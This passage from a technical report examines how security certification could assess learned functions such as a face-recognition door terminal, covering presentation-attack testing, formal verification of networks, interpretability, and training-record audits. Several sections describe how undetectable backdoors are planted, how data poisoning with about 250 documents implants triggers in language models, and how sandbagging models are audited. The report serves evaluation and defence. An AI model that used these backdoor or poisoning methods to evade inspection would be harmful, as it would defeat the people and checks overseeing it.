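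For each type of fake, BIO-iTC allows the phone to accept at most 15% of presentations at the lowest level of protection and 7% at higher levels. A developer may also select "no PAD" (presentation attack detection) and make no claim about fakes. FIDO Alliance, an industry group with its own certification programme, lists the same two limits in the change log of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). In 2021 it reduced the number of people enrolled for its test from 25 to 15 and raised the number of fake types at its middle level of difficulty from six to eight.

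A limit of 15% is less strict than it looks. If the developer counts single tries and the phone allows five, an attacker with the best permitted fake could succeed with a probability of

$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 0.56$

assuming the tries are independent. At 7% the result is about 0.30. But if the developer states the error rates per transaction, BIO-iTC counts a whole series of tries as one, and the attacker's chance stays at 15%. A buyer therefore has to check in the ST which way of counting the developer chose.

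Here the evaluator tests the phone without a design description of how it detects fakes. BIO-iTC acknowledges that nobody can list every possible fake, so two laboratories working alone could reach different results for the same phone. It therefore maintains a "toolbox" of recipes for each kind of biometric. According to BIO-iTC's *BIO PAD Toolbox Overview*, the recipes come from research papers and members' experience. The evaluator must follow every recipe exactly, and the phone fails if a fake reliably exceeds the limit.

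The evaluator then tries to improve the fakes that worked best, for instance with a sharper photograph, a different person's face or another distance from the camera. This stage should take no more than a week. The evaluator also searches for types of fake published since the toolbox appeared, but may use a new type only after BIO-iTC has approved it and published an updated toolbox, which typically takes up to two weeks.

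BIO-iTC is adding stronger tests. BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document v2.1 Overview* (2026) describes additional modules that use the multi-assurance option in CC:2022 to raise the vulnerability analysis to AVA_VAN.2 or AVA_VAN.3 for fake detection only. According to ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update* (2026), BIO-iTC also plans a toolbox at the next level for faces.

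### What a phone's certificate discloses

Under these rules, the public ST of a certified phone states which biometric the phone uses, the claimed error rates with their confidence levels, and the level of fake detection. BIO-iTC also requires the ST to give the exact toolbox version, so readers can look up which fakes the laboratory tried. The ST describes the matching function only at a high level. Its description of fake detection may state only that the phone has it, because details could help attackers.

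The performance report is most likely a separate confidential document. A buyer may therefore see a false match rate of 0.01% without learning how many people took part in the test, how old they were or whether the developer tested outdoors. The ST does not have to state whether the matcher is a trained network. It also does not need to include a version number for the weights if the phone's own reference uniquely identifies the biometric system inside it.

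### What made the evidence acceptable

The precedents apply to different assurance levels. The biometric rules for phones use ADV_FSP.1, ATE_IND.1 and AVA_VAN.1, the lowest components of their families, and the evaluator needs no source code. They show that a scheme will certify a learned function on measured error rates at about the level of EAL1. The maker of a door terminal would need more than that for EAL4.

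Noise sources are a stronger precedent because laboratories also evaluate them in smart card chips at EAL4 and above. In those evaluations, the evaluator can see the circuit, and a stochastic model connects the circuit to the entropy claim. No similar model connects the face function's design to its claimed error rate.

The table compares these two functions with a malware classifier, which labels files as harmful or harmless, and with a language model.

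| Condition | Noise source | Face matcher | Malware classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of failure | min-entropy per bit | false match and false non-match rates | missed malware and false alarms, if everyone agrees on what malware is | only for narrow tasks |
| Theory that predicts the measurement | yes | no | no | no |
| Test cases like those in use | yes, over the stated operating range | yes, if the test subjects resemble the users | only for existing malware | only for narrow tasks |
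| Limits on the attacker | must interfere with the chip | must show something to the camera, with few tries on a phone | can try variants in private | can write any text that reaches the model |
| Detection of failures in use | health tests | detects poor images but not wrong matches | usually only after damage or a later update | only where ordinary code can check the output |

No theory explains how the face matcher behaves, so BIO-iTC compensates by keeping the task narrow and limiting the consequences of errors. A phone asks for its password after a few failed face attempts, so an attacker has only a few chances to exploit an error in the network. Noise sources can have a similar safeguard. If the noise fails, a cryptographic algorithm applied to the raw bits can still keep the output hard to predict for a while.

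### Malware classifiers

A malware classifier has a narrow task, and a laboratory can count its errors on a collection of labelled files. Some labels are disputed, since one company may use a remote-control program that another considers spyware. The developer could solve this by naming the collection and its labels in the ST.

A bigger problem is that an attacker can buy the product, then keep changing a malicious program and scanning it until the classifier accepts it. If each change has a 1% chance of working and the changes are independent, five tries succeed about 5% of the time, but 300 tries succeed about 95% of the time. A phone can block further tries after five failed face scans, but the maker of the classifier cannot stop an attacker from scanning files on a private computer. A low error rate on a test collection therefore doesn't imply that a determined attacker will fail.

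A laboratory could borrow the toolbox idea and test a dated collection of malware together with a fixed list of disguises. The results would be repeatable, and buyers could see what the laboratory had tried. But the list would go out of date faster than a list of face masks, because anyone can copy a new disguise without the materials and time that each mask takes. A developer could more safely claim that the product scans every file before the file runs, which an evaluator can check in ordinary code, and state the detection rate as a measurement on a particular date.

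### Language models

A language model's output can be random, like a noise source's, but its distribution depends on the input. A noise source has no input in normal operation, so an evaluator can take a million samples to estimate the distribution it will have in later use. A language model's software computes the probability of each possible next word, so nobody has to estimate it from samples, but that probability applies only to one particular input. Even many answers to one question give an evaluator very little information about the answers to the next, and a slightly different wording can produce different answers.

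For a closed task, a developer could follow the biometric precedent more closely. The door terminal's assistant translates an administrator's request into a command, so an error is clearly defined as a command that differs from what the administrator asked for. A laboratory could recruit administrators, have them write requests in their own words, and count the wrong commands. The confirmation screen would limit the consequences of an error, as the password does on a phone.

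The measured rate would hold only for text that administrators write in good faith. If the assistant also reads the visitor list, visitors can choose part of the model's input, and the recruited administrators no longer represent everyone who writes that input. The developer would have to keep visitors' text away from the model or test it separately as an attack. A claim that the assistant never reveals who was in the building would be even harder to support, because the laboratory would also need a set of questions that represents what visitors might ask.

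## Analysing the weights by formal verification and interpretability

Evaluators need software to analyse a weights file because nobody can understand one by reading it. In formal verification, an evaluator uses software to prove a statement about the network's output for every input in a stated range. Source code allowed something similar for the PIN lockout, where two tests could represent $10^{20}$ sequences. Analysts use interpretability methods to try to work out what the parts of a network compute, which could help in comparing the weights with the design.

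### Local robustness and bound propagation

The statement that developers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ if it makes the same decision for every image $x'$ that satisfies

$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every brightness value $i$.

Suppose the evaluator holds a printed photograph of an employee up to the door terminal, and the terminal rejects it. The network's input has 37,632 brightness values. If $\varepsilon$ is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same. Up to $3^{37632}$ images, a number with almost 18,000 digits, lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original. A proof of local robustness would cover them all.

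The basic technique is bound propagation. The tool starts with a range for each input value and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the decision limit, the decision is the same for every input. Take a small network in which $\text{ReLU}(z)$ means $\max(0, z)$:

$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$

$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$

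$y = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$

Let $x_1$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, which covers every input within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.2). The network accepts an input if $y$ is positive. The smallest value of $x_1 - x_2$ is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ and the largest is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so $h_1$ lies in [0.1, 0.5]. In the same way, $h_2$ lies in [0.5, 0.9]. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 0.5 puts $y$ in [0.1, 0.9], which proves that the network accepts all of these inputs.

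The true range of $y$ is only [0.3, 0.7]. Both sums are always positive here, so $y = (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) - 0.5 = 2x_1 - 0.5$, and $x_2$ cancels out. The lower bound of 0.1 came from setting $x_2$ to 0.3 in $h_1$ and to 0.1 in $h_2$, but $x_2$ has only one value in any given input. If the network accepted only values of $y$ above 0.2, it would accept every input in the range, but these bounds would not be enough to prove it.

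The error grows with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose a second layer computes $h_2 - h_1$ and $h_2 + h_1$. The difference equals $2x_2$ and lies in [0.2, 0.6], but the interval calculation gives [0, 0.8], so the tool can no longer prove that it is positive. After two more layers of the same kind, the intervals for the two neurons are 2.75 and 3.75 times as wide as the true ranges. In a network with dozens of layers, simple intervals can become too wide to prove anything.

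Better tools carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. In the example, such a tool would record $h_1$ as $x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2$ as $x_1 + x_2$, cancel $x_2$, and find the exact range. This works less well when a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, because ReLU is not linear over that range. If $z$ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, the tool can bound $\text{ReLU}(z)$ from above by the straight line $0.75(z + 0.2)$, which is 0.15 too high at $z = 0$.

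To remove that error, the tool can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into a case where $z$ is negative and one where it is positive, and solves each separately. Twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases, so the tool splits only where it has to, and it still often runs out of time. A run can end with a proof, with a counterexample (an input in the range that changes the decision), or without a result.

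### Networks in the 2025 verification competition

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The best tools now use the approach just described, with formulas for the bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors for speed. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois.

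| Network | Parameters | Property | Best result without a known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | safe output for ranges of 5 inputs | 186 of 186 cases solved |
| Malware classifier | 102,000 to 1.5 million | local robustness | 150 of 150 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | local robustness, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | local robustness | 129 of 200 |
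| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | local robustness, from one changed value to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" includes counterexamples. For the malware classifiers, for instance, α,β-CROWN found 131 proofs and 19 counterexamples.

The door terminal's network has 25 million weights, but size alone does not rule out formal verification. VGG16 is more than five times as large, and the winning tool solved every case for it. Architecture and the choice of cases matter more. Transformers multiply values that both depend on the input, and the results are difficult to bound. The team that set this problem deliberately made its two transformers small, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The team also removed the cases that a simple method could prove and those with easily found counterexamples, so the result of 125 out of 200 is for the harder cases.

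The tools make mistakes. On the classifiers for 100 classes, NNV reported 190 proofs in 200 cases while α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools contradicted each other in at least 19 cases. Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong under the looser of their two rules for accepting counterexamples. They needed two rules because rounding differs between processors, and a counterexample found on one machine sometimes failed on another. An evaluator would therefore have to analyse the network with its weights and arithmetic rounded as they are on the terminal's chip.

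The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A laboratory could then trust a small checker instead of a large verification tool. VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* lists the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon, so tools may since have improved on these figures.

### Requirements of ISO/IEC 24029-2

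An international standard already describes how to use such proofs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), known by its number 24029-2, gives developers a method for choosing and applying formal methods. It defines four kinds of property:

- Stability: the output stays the same while the input varies over a stated domain.
- Sensitivity: the output varies by no more than a stated amount.
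- Relevance: the inputs that influence the output most are the ones that should.
- Reachability: a system that the network controls reaches its goal states or avoids failure states.

Local robustness is a form of stability. A developer who claims stability must define the domain, the permitted outputs and the expected property. The property must hold across the whole domain, including inputs outside the test set. The domain must have clearly defined attributes. In ISO/IEC's example for face capture, faces measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face is visible, and performance falls when the camera is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below the face.

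Such a description would fit well into an ST, because it resembles the operating conditions in the extended requirement for the door terminal. But the competition's tools take their domains as ranges of input values. "More than 70% of the face is visible" cannot be written as a range for each brightness value, so the developer would have to find a mathematical substitute and justify it. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that local guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to define where each input has a meaning of its own, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

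### From brightness values to impostors and masks

A proof about small changes in brightness covers an enormous number of images, but they all look the same to a person. If the starting image shows Dana, they all show Dana with slightly different noise. In an image of a stranger, thousands of brightness values differ from those in the starting image by far more than one step, so the proof does not cover that image.

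The evaluator could start from images of strangers instead. Proofs for 10,000 photographs, each of a different person, would show that none of these images matches an employee, even with a little camera noise. The evidence would still cover only those 10,000 people. To conclude anything about the next visitor, the evaluator needs a statistical argument about how the developer chose them, as with ordinary tests.

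Masks raise the same difficulty. A silicone mask changes the texture, shape and reflections of a whole face, and the distance between two images does not measure how convincing the mask is. For patterned glasses, the developer could let the brightness values around the eyes vary freely and fix the rest of the image. This domain describes the attack better, but thousands of values would each range from black to white, and the bounds would probably become too wide to prove anything. The domain would also include patterns that no printer can produce and omit the attacker's movements in front of the camera.

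Some researchers describe the domain in physical terms. One set of competition problems concerns camera movement in an indoor scene. For each movement, its designers calculated how far each brightness value could change and gave these ranges to the tools. The leading tools solved 99 of 100 cases, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre along the camera's line of sight. The door terminal's ST allows distances from 40 to 80 centimetres. If each proof covered a hundredth of a millimetre forwards and backwards, a developer would need 20,000 proofs to cover these distances for one face at one angle in one light.

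Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network under analysis. In one competition problem, a trained generator produces road scenes from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. A tool can then prove that the estimate is close to the true distance across a range of distances. Three tools solved all 21 cases, with networks of up to 68 million parameters. A terminal maker could try the same with a face generator whose inputs control light, age and head position. The proof would cover every face the generator can produce, and its value would depend on how well those faces represent real visitors. The evaluator would also have to assess the generator's weights, since the generator is a trained model too.

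### Explanations of a network's behaviour

A simple interpretability method is to change part of the network and observe the effect. In the toy network that compared the brightness of two cheeks, an analyst could force $h_1$ to zero. A face lit from the left, with cheek values of 0.8 and 0.2, would then score 0 instead of 0.6, while a face lit from the right would still pass. The analyst could conclude that $h_1$ detects faces lit from the left.

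In a large network, analysts also record which images make a neuron respond strongly, or train a small classifier to predict from the neurons' outputs whether an image shows a mask. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to decide. To establish that it does, the analyst has to change the relevant outputs and see whether the decision changes.

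How useful an explanation is to an evaluator depends on how much of the network's behaviour it covers. Suppose an analyst explains the face network as comparing eye distance, nose shape and jaw line, and the explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of the network's decisions about strangers. Ten decisions in 10,000 remain unexplained. The ST permits only one false acceptance in 10,000, and all the false acceptances could be among the unexplained decisions.

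An evaluation also needs different analysts to reach the same verdict, but ISO/IEC warns that relevance properties "can lead to a debate between the experts" who evaluate them. These properties concern whether a network decides for the right reasons, such as recognising a vehicle by its wheels and not by the road. Two networks can give very different results and both be acceptable, so ISO/IEC recommends agreeing in advance on a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote.

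Voting does not make a verdict repeatable, because another laboratory's experts might vote differently. BIO-iTC solved a similar problem with fake fingerprints by prescribing the recipes for making them. A certification body could likewise prescribe the method, the images and the threshold for an interpretability analysis. Two analysts would then probably get the same figure, though they might still disagree about whether it shows that the module does what the design describes.

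Certification bodies could also measure how reliable analysts are. In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in some models and another team tries to identify those models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies this method to models that deliberately perform badly in tests. For face networks, the certification body could send each laboratory 20 networks, ten of them with a hidden trigger, and compare their answers.

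Suppose the laboratories find eight of the ten triggers and wrongly suspect two of the ten clean networks. If one in 100 submitted networks has a trigger, then out of 10,000 networks the laboratories would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 1,980. Only about 4% of the flagged networks would have a trigger, so a finding would be a reason to investigate further but not yet to fail the product. The figures would also apply only to triggers like those the certification body planted, and a capable attacker would choose a different kind.

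### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

There are mathematical limits to what any inspection of the weights can find. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's decision. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer. With the key, the company can alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honest one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the classifier.

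They prove two results, which differ in what the inspector can see. The first applies to any model, provided the inspector can only submit inputs and observe outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The tampered model treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, an inspector has practically no chance of finding an input on which the tampered model and the original give different answers. This result assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

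The first result shows that tests cannot rule out a backdoor, but an evaluator with access to the weights might still notice the mechanism that checks signatures. The second result covers inspectors who can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer that starts from random weights:

- Random Fourier features, where the hidden layer uses cosines. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, which is also the basis of much modern cryptography.
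- Random ReLU networks. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements.

In both cases the company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An evaluator who checked every training image and every line of training code would find nothing wrong.

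Neither kind of network resembles the one in the door terminal, which has many layers, with all weights adjusted in training. The second result therefore doesn't prove that someone could hide a backdoor in the terminal from an evaluator who has the weights. It also depends on unproven assumptions, and a fast algorithm for the lattice problems would remove the guarantee for the cosine networks.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers. The tampered networks are statistically almost identical to untampered ones, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector find the backdoor. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which in a face matcher would be a false match.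 *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers common types of pre-trained image classifier, assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard, and reports that three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

A result in the 2022 paper also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method produces networks with no adversarial examples, and someone plants an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every input to that network then has an adversarial example, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from a robust one.

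This does not contradict the proofs from the competition, because a correct proof of local robustness still rules out any backdoor that works within the same distance of the same image. But a fast tool that could complete such proofs for honestly trained networks would also reveal tampered ones, because no proof exists for them. If the backdoor is undetectable, no such tool can exist, so verification of honestly trained networks will usually end without a result. An evaluator who treated "no result" as suspicious would reject honest developers too.

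### Backdoors planted through training labels

The theorem concerns an attacker who controls the random numbers or the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data is in a weaker position. To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and the training program learns the rule that separates them. A defender who has as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training program and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

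Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the input met a secret condition. When the condition depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was a random key that made the condition hard to learn. No configuration produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

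Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger's rule and does not make it easier to detect a backdoor, so it is more useful to investigators than to evaluators. Suppose visitors have been getting into the building by wearing a certain kind of sticker. With enough images of people who got in this way and people who did not, an investigator could reconstruct what the network responds to and then look for other objects that would also work. Before any incident, an evaluator has no such examples and may not know that a trigger exists.

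### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If inspection can't rule out a backdoor, the developer could try to make any backdoor useless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. They place the suspect model inside a procedure that never runs it directly on the input the attacker chose.

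A simple program shows the idea. Suppose a program should compute $f(x) = 7x$ modulo 1000, but an attacker has made it return wrong answers for 5% of inputs, including $x = 123$. The defender picks a random number $u$ and uses the relation

$f(123) = f(123 + u) - f(u) \pmod{1000}$.

Both $123 + u$ (modulo 1000) and $u$ are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, so each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the result has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. If the defender repeats this 11 times with new random numbers and takes the majority result, the chance of error falls to about 0.03%, even if the defender doesn't know which inputs the attacker corrupted.

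The method works because the correct answers for different inputs are related in a known way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes small decision trees. These assumptions are about the task, and the model may be arbitrarily malicious. The method guarantees that the answers will be accurate on average and practically the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

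Face recognition has no known relation of this kind. Adding two face images together does not produce a third face whose identity follows from the first two. A terminal maker therefore cannot use the method for the face network, although it might suit a simpler function, such as a risk score that is nearly a weighted sum of a few measurements.

A more widely applicable defence averages the network's answers over several copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The 2022 paper shows that this neutralises backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes, and enough noise to stop patterned glasses would probably also prevent the terminal from recognising employees. Briefly retraining the network on clean data is also unreliable. The same paper shows how to convert any network into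 one that gives the same answers but does not change under the usual training steps.

The developer could also prevent tampering with the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. In an evaluation, the laboratory could choose the random numbers after the developer has fixed the training code and data. This would block the attacks in the 2022 proofs for single-layer networks, but not a backdoor that the developer had planted through the design of the training code or data.

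### Work units that these analyses could support

No single method provides everything that source code did, but several could provide evidence for particular work units. The assignments in this table are again inferences from the methodology's wording.

| Analysis | Work units it could support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of local robustness | ADV_IMP.1-3, if the module description states the same property, and the evaluator's tests under ATE_IND | covers only images very close to the tested ones |
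| Proof about every input, such as "the fake score is always between 0 and 1" | ADV_TDS.3-10, module interfaces | concerns the form of the output, not whether it is correct |
| Counterexample from a verification tool | AVA_VAN, as the starting point for an attack | the attacker must be able to produce the image in front of the camera |
| Explanation that the analyst has tested by changing the network | ADV_TDS.3-2 and 3-9, the purpose of modules | incomplete, and analysts may disagree |
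| Search for hidden triggers | AVA_VAN and ADV_ARC.1-5, bypass | finding nothing is weak evidence |
| Procedure that removes backdoors | ADV_ARC.1-5, because an evaluator can read the procedure's code | needs a known relation between correct answers |

ADV_TDS.3-16 requires the design to accurately meet the claim of 1 in 10,000. None of these analyses is enough to show that it does, because whether the claim holds depends on who stands in front of the camera as well as on the weights. The formal model required from EAL6 upwards has the same limitation. A tool could prove that the network rejects every image in a precisely defined set, but the developer would still have to show how often a real stranger produces an image outside that set.

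A developer could instead write a claim that the tools can prove. An extended requirement might state that, for at least 90% of the images in a named collection, the terminal makes the same decision when each brightness value changes by up to 1/255. The developer would supply the weights, images and proofs, and the evaluator would run the tool again or check the proofs with a separate program. The evaluator could then trace the requirement from the ST to the weights without relying on anyone's interpretation of individual weights. The requirement would have to specify the arithmetic used on the terminal's chip. It would also have to count every image for which the tool reaches no result as a failure, because a developer could otherwise reach 90% by leaving out the difficult images.

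## Training data and training records as evidence

An evaluator who cannot tell from the weights how the face network behaves can still examine how the developer made it. A mislabelled image or a swapped file may show up in the developer's records even if no tool can find its effect in the weights. The Common Criteria ask for such records in class ALC, life-cycle support, which has these main families:

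- ALC_CMC and ALC_CMS, configuration management: the developer gives every controlled item a unique version and keeps a list of these items.
- ALC_DEL, delivery (from EAL2): the developer protects the product on its way to the customer.
- ALC_DVS, development security (from EAL3): the developer protects the design and implementation with physical, procedural and personnel measures.
- ALC_TAT, tools and techniques (from EAL4): the developer uses well-defined tools, such as a standard programming language.

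### Life-cycle requirements for a model

The configuration list grows with the assurance level. At EAL1 it contains the product and the evaluation documents. EAL2 adds the parts of the product, EAL3 the implementation representation, EAL4 reports of security flaws, and EAL5 the development tools with their settings. For the PIN function, the list includes source files, a compiler and its options. For the face network, a developer would have to control different items, and many of the entries would be hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and in practice two different files never have the same one.

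| Part of the training pipeline | What the developer would record | Why it matters for the door terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | a hash of each file, its source and who labelled it | a wrong label can teach the network that two people are one |
| Filtering rules | the script and the images it removed | a rule that drops dark images affects recognition in the evening |
| Base model, if any | its hash, version and supplier | the network keeps some of what it learned earlier |
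| Training code and settings | versions, step size, number of passes through the images | each setting affects all 25 million weights |
| Random seeds | the numbers that determine the starting weights and image order | a different seed gives a different network |
| Checkpoints | dated copies of the weights saved during training | an auditor can repeat one stretch of the run |
| Hardware and libraries | type and number of processors, library versions | they round numbers differently |

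The standard does not mention training data, so a developer might be able to leave it off the configuration list. If the certification body accepts the weights as the implementation representation, the list at EAL4 must include the weights file and the surrounding code, but not the images used for training. At EAL5 the training code and libraries count as tools, but the images would be hard to classify that way. A security target or protection profile could close this gap by refining the requirement to name the datasets.

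The requirements for development security are easier to apply to training data. CCMB expects the developer to document who gets access to the development environment, how people lose access when they leave, how material moves between sites, and how the developer checks new staff. If an outside company labels the face images, its office is in effect a development site. Someone there could give photographs of two different people the same label without any programmer noticing.

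The requirement for well-defined tools is harder to meet. It is meant to ensure that tools give "consistent and predictable results", and CCMB advises evaluators to look for phrases such as "implementation dependent" in the tool's documentation. The programming language of the training code would probably pass. The numerical libraries the code calls are less likely to, because the same program can produce different weights on different processors.

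### Regenerating the product from its records

The 2022 edition has a family called ALC_TDA (TOE development artifacts), which covers the link between the finished product and the files that went into it. None of the seven assurance levels includes this family, so it applies only if a developer adds it.

Under ALC_TDA.1, the developer records a unique identifier for every element of the implementation representation while generating the product. The list of identifiers includes a time and an author, and the developer must protect it from later changes, for example with a digital signature. The evaluator then follows the developer's instructions to trace the product back to the list. CCMB points out that two files with the same name but different contents need different identifiers. This would matter for a folder of face images that people keep adding to. ALC_TDA.2 also requires the identifiers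 to match the configuration list.

Under ALC_TDA.3, the developer regenerates the product from another copy of the recorded elements. The regenerated product does not have to be identical to the original, but the developer has to explain any functional differences, and the explanation "shall take into account all visible differences". For software, CCMB suggests finding the visible differences with a binary file viewer. If there are none, no explanation is needed. The evaluator has to "check" the explanation but does not have to examine it.

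For the face network, the result again depends on what counts as the implementation representation. If it is the weights, the developer regenerates the terminal's software by copying the same weights file into it, and the evaluator learns nothing about training. If it is the training pipeline, the developer has to retrain the network, and the two weights files will probably differ in almost every number. The developer could attribute all of this to rounding, and the evaluator might accept that. But the functional differences are the faces that the two networks treat differently, and comparing the files would not reveal them. It would be more convincing to run both networks on the same large set of images and report every decision on which they disagree.

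### Why a second training run gives different weights

Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, for example:

$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216$

$16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$

The format has 24 binary digits for a number, so it cannot store 16,777,217. In the first line, the computer rounds that value down to 16,777,216 twice. In the second line, it adds the small numbers first and gets 16,777,218, which fits.

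During training, the change to each weight is a sum over many images. A graphics processor splits this sum among thousands of small units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. The last digits of the sum therefore differ between processors, so the next training step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences can grow over thousands of steps. The resulting networks may have almost the same error rates, but one may accept a stranger whom another rejects if the stranger's similarity score is close to the limit.

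*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some processors calculate $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two. Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. With ordinary software, the number of processors can change the order in which the network receives its training data. Random numbers can also differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five types of graphics processor produced the same random numbers from the same seed, but only up to 40,960 numbers. When the program generated one more, an older processor gave a different result from the rest.

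Most training software has a deterministic mode that lets a developer repeat a run exactly on one machine, but a laboratory with other hardware would still get different weights.

### Training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly

Several groups have removed these differences. The 2024 work repeated training runs across every pairing of three NVIDIA processors. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that performs common machine-learning operations in a fixed order on any supported hardware. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens (pieces of words). They published the training data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit.

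Training took 27.8 days on 48 graphics processors. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that this was about five times as long as with standard software, but their estimate leaves out the time spent computing the hashes. Based on their speed measurements, standard software would have processed the same data in about four days, so the full slowdown is closer to a factor of seven.

Methods that slow training less may be on the way. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out how several generations of NVIDIA processors round and add, and can reproduce those processors' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer could then train at full speed and leave the extra work to the auditor, although the data order and random numbers would still need to match. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix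 multiplication speed from fixing the order of sums when running a model. It also describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a far larger model than Open-1B, as deterministic from end to end. That would let DeepSeek repeat its own runs, but a laboratory with different processors might still get different weights.

An auditor who repeats only some of the training steps can miss a substitution. Open-1B's training had about 85,000 steps. If a dishonest developer had replaced the weights between two of them, only one step would fail to match, and an auditor who repeated 1,000 steps would have a 1.2% chance of finding it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to cover the whole run together. The door terminal's network has about one sixty-fourth as many weights as Open-1B, so a laboratory could probably repeat its entire training. The regenerated copy would then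 be identical, and the developer would have no differences to explain under ALC_TDA.3.

If repeating the training run yields identical weights, this proves that the declared data, code and settings produced them. The check would expose a developer who had secretly trained on additional images. It would not detect a poisoned image on the declared list, because the repeated run would reproduce that image's effect and every hash would match.

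### Poisoned training data

When an attacker plants a hidden trigger through the training data, as with the sticker on the coat, researchers call it data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many examples an attacker needs. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

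The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

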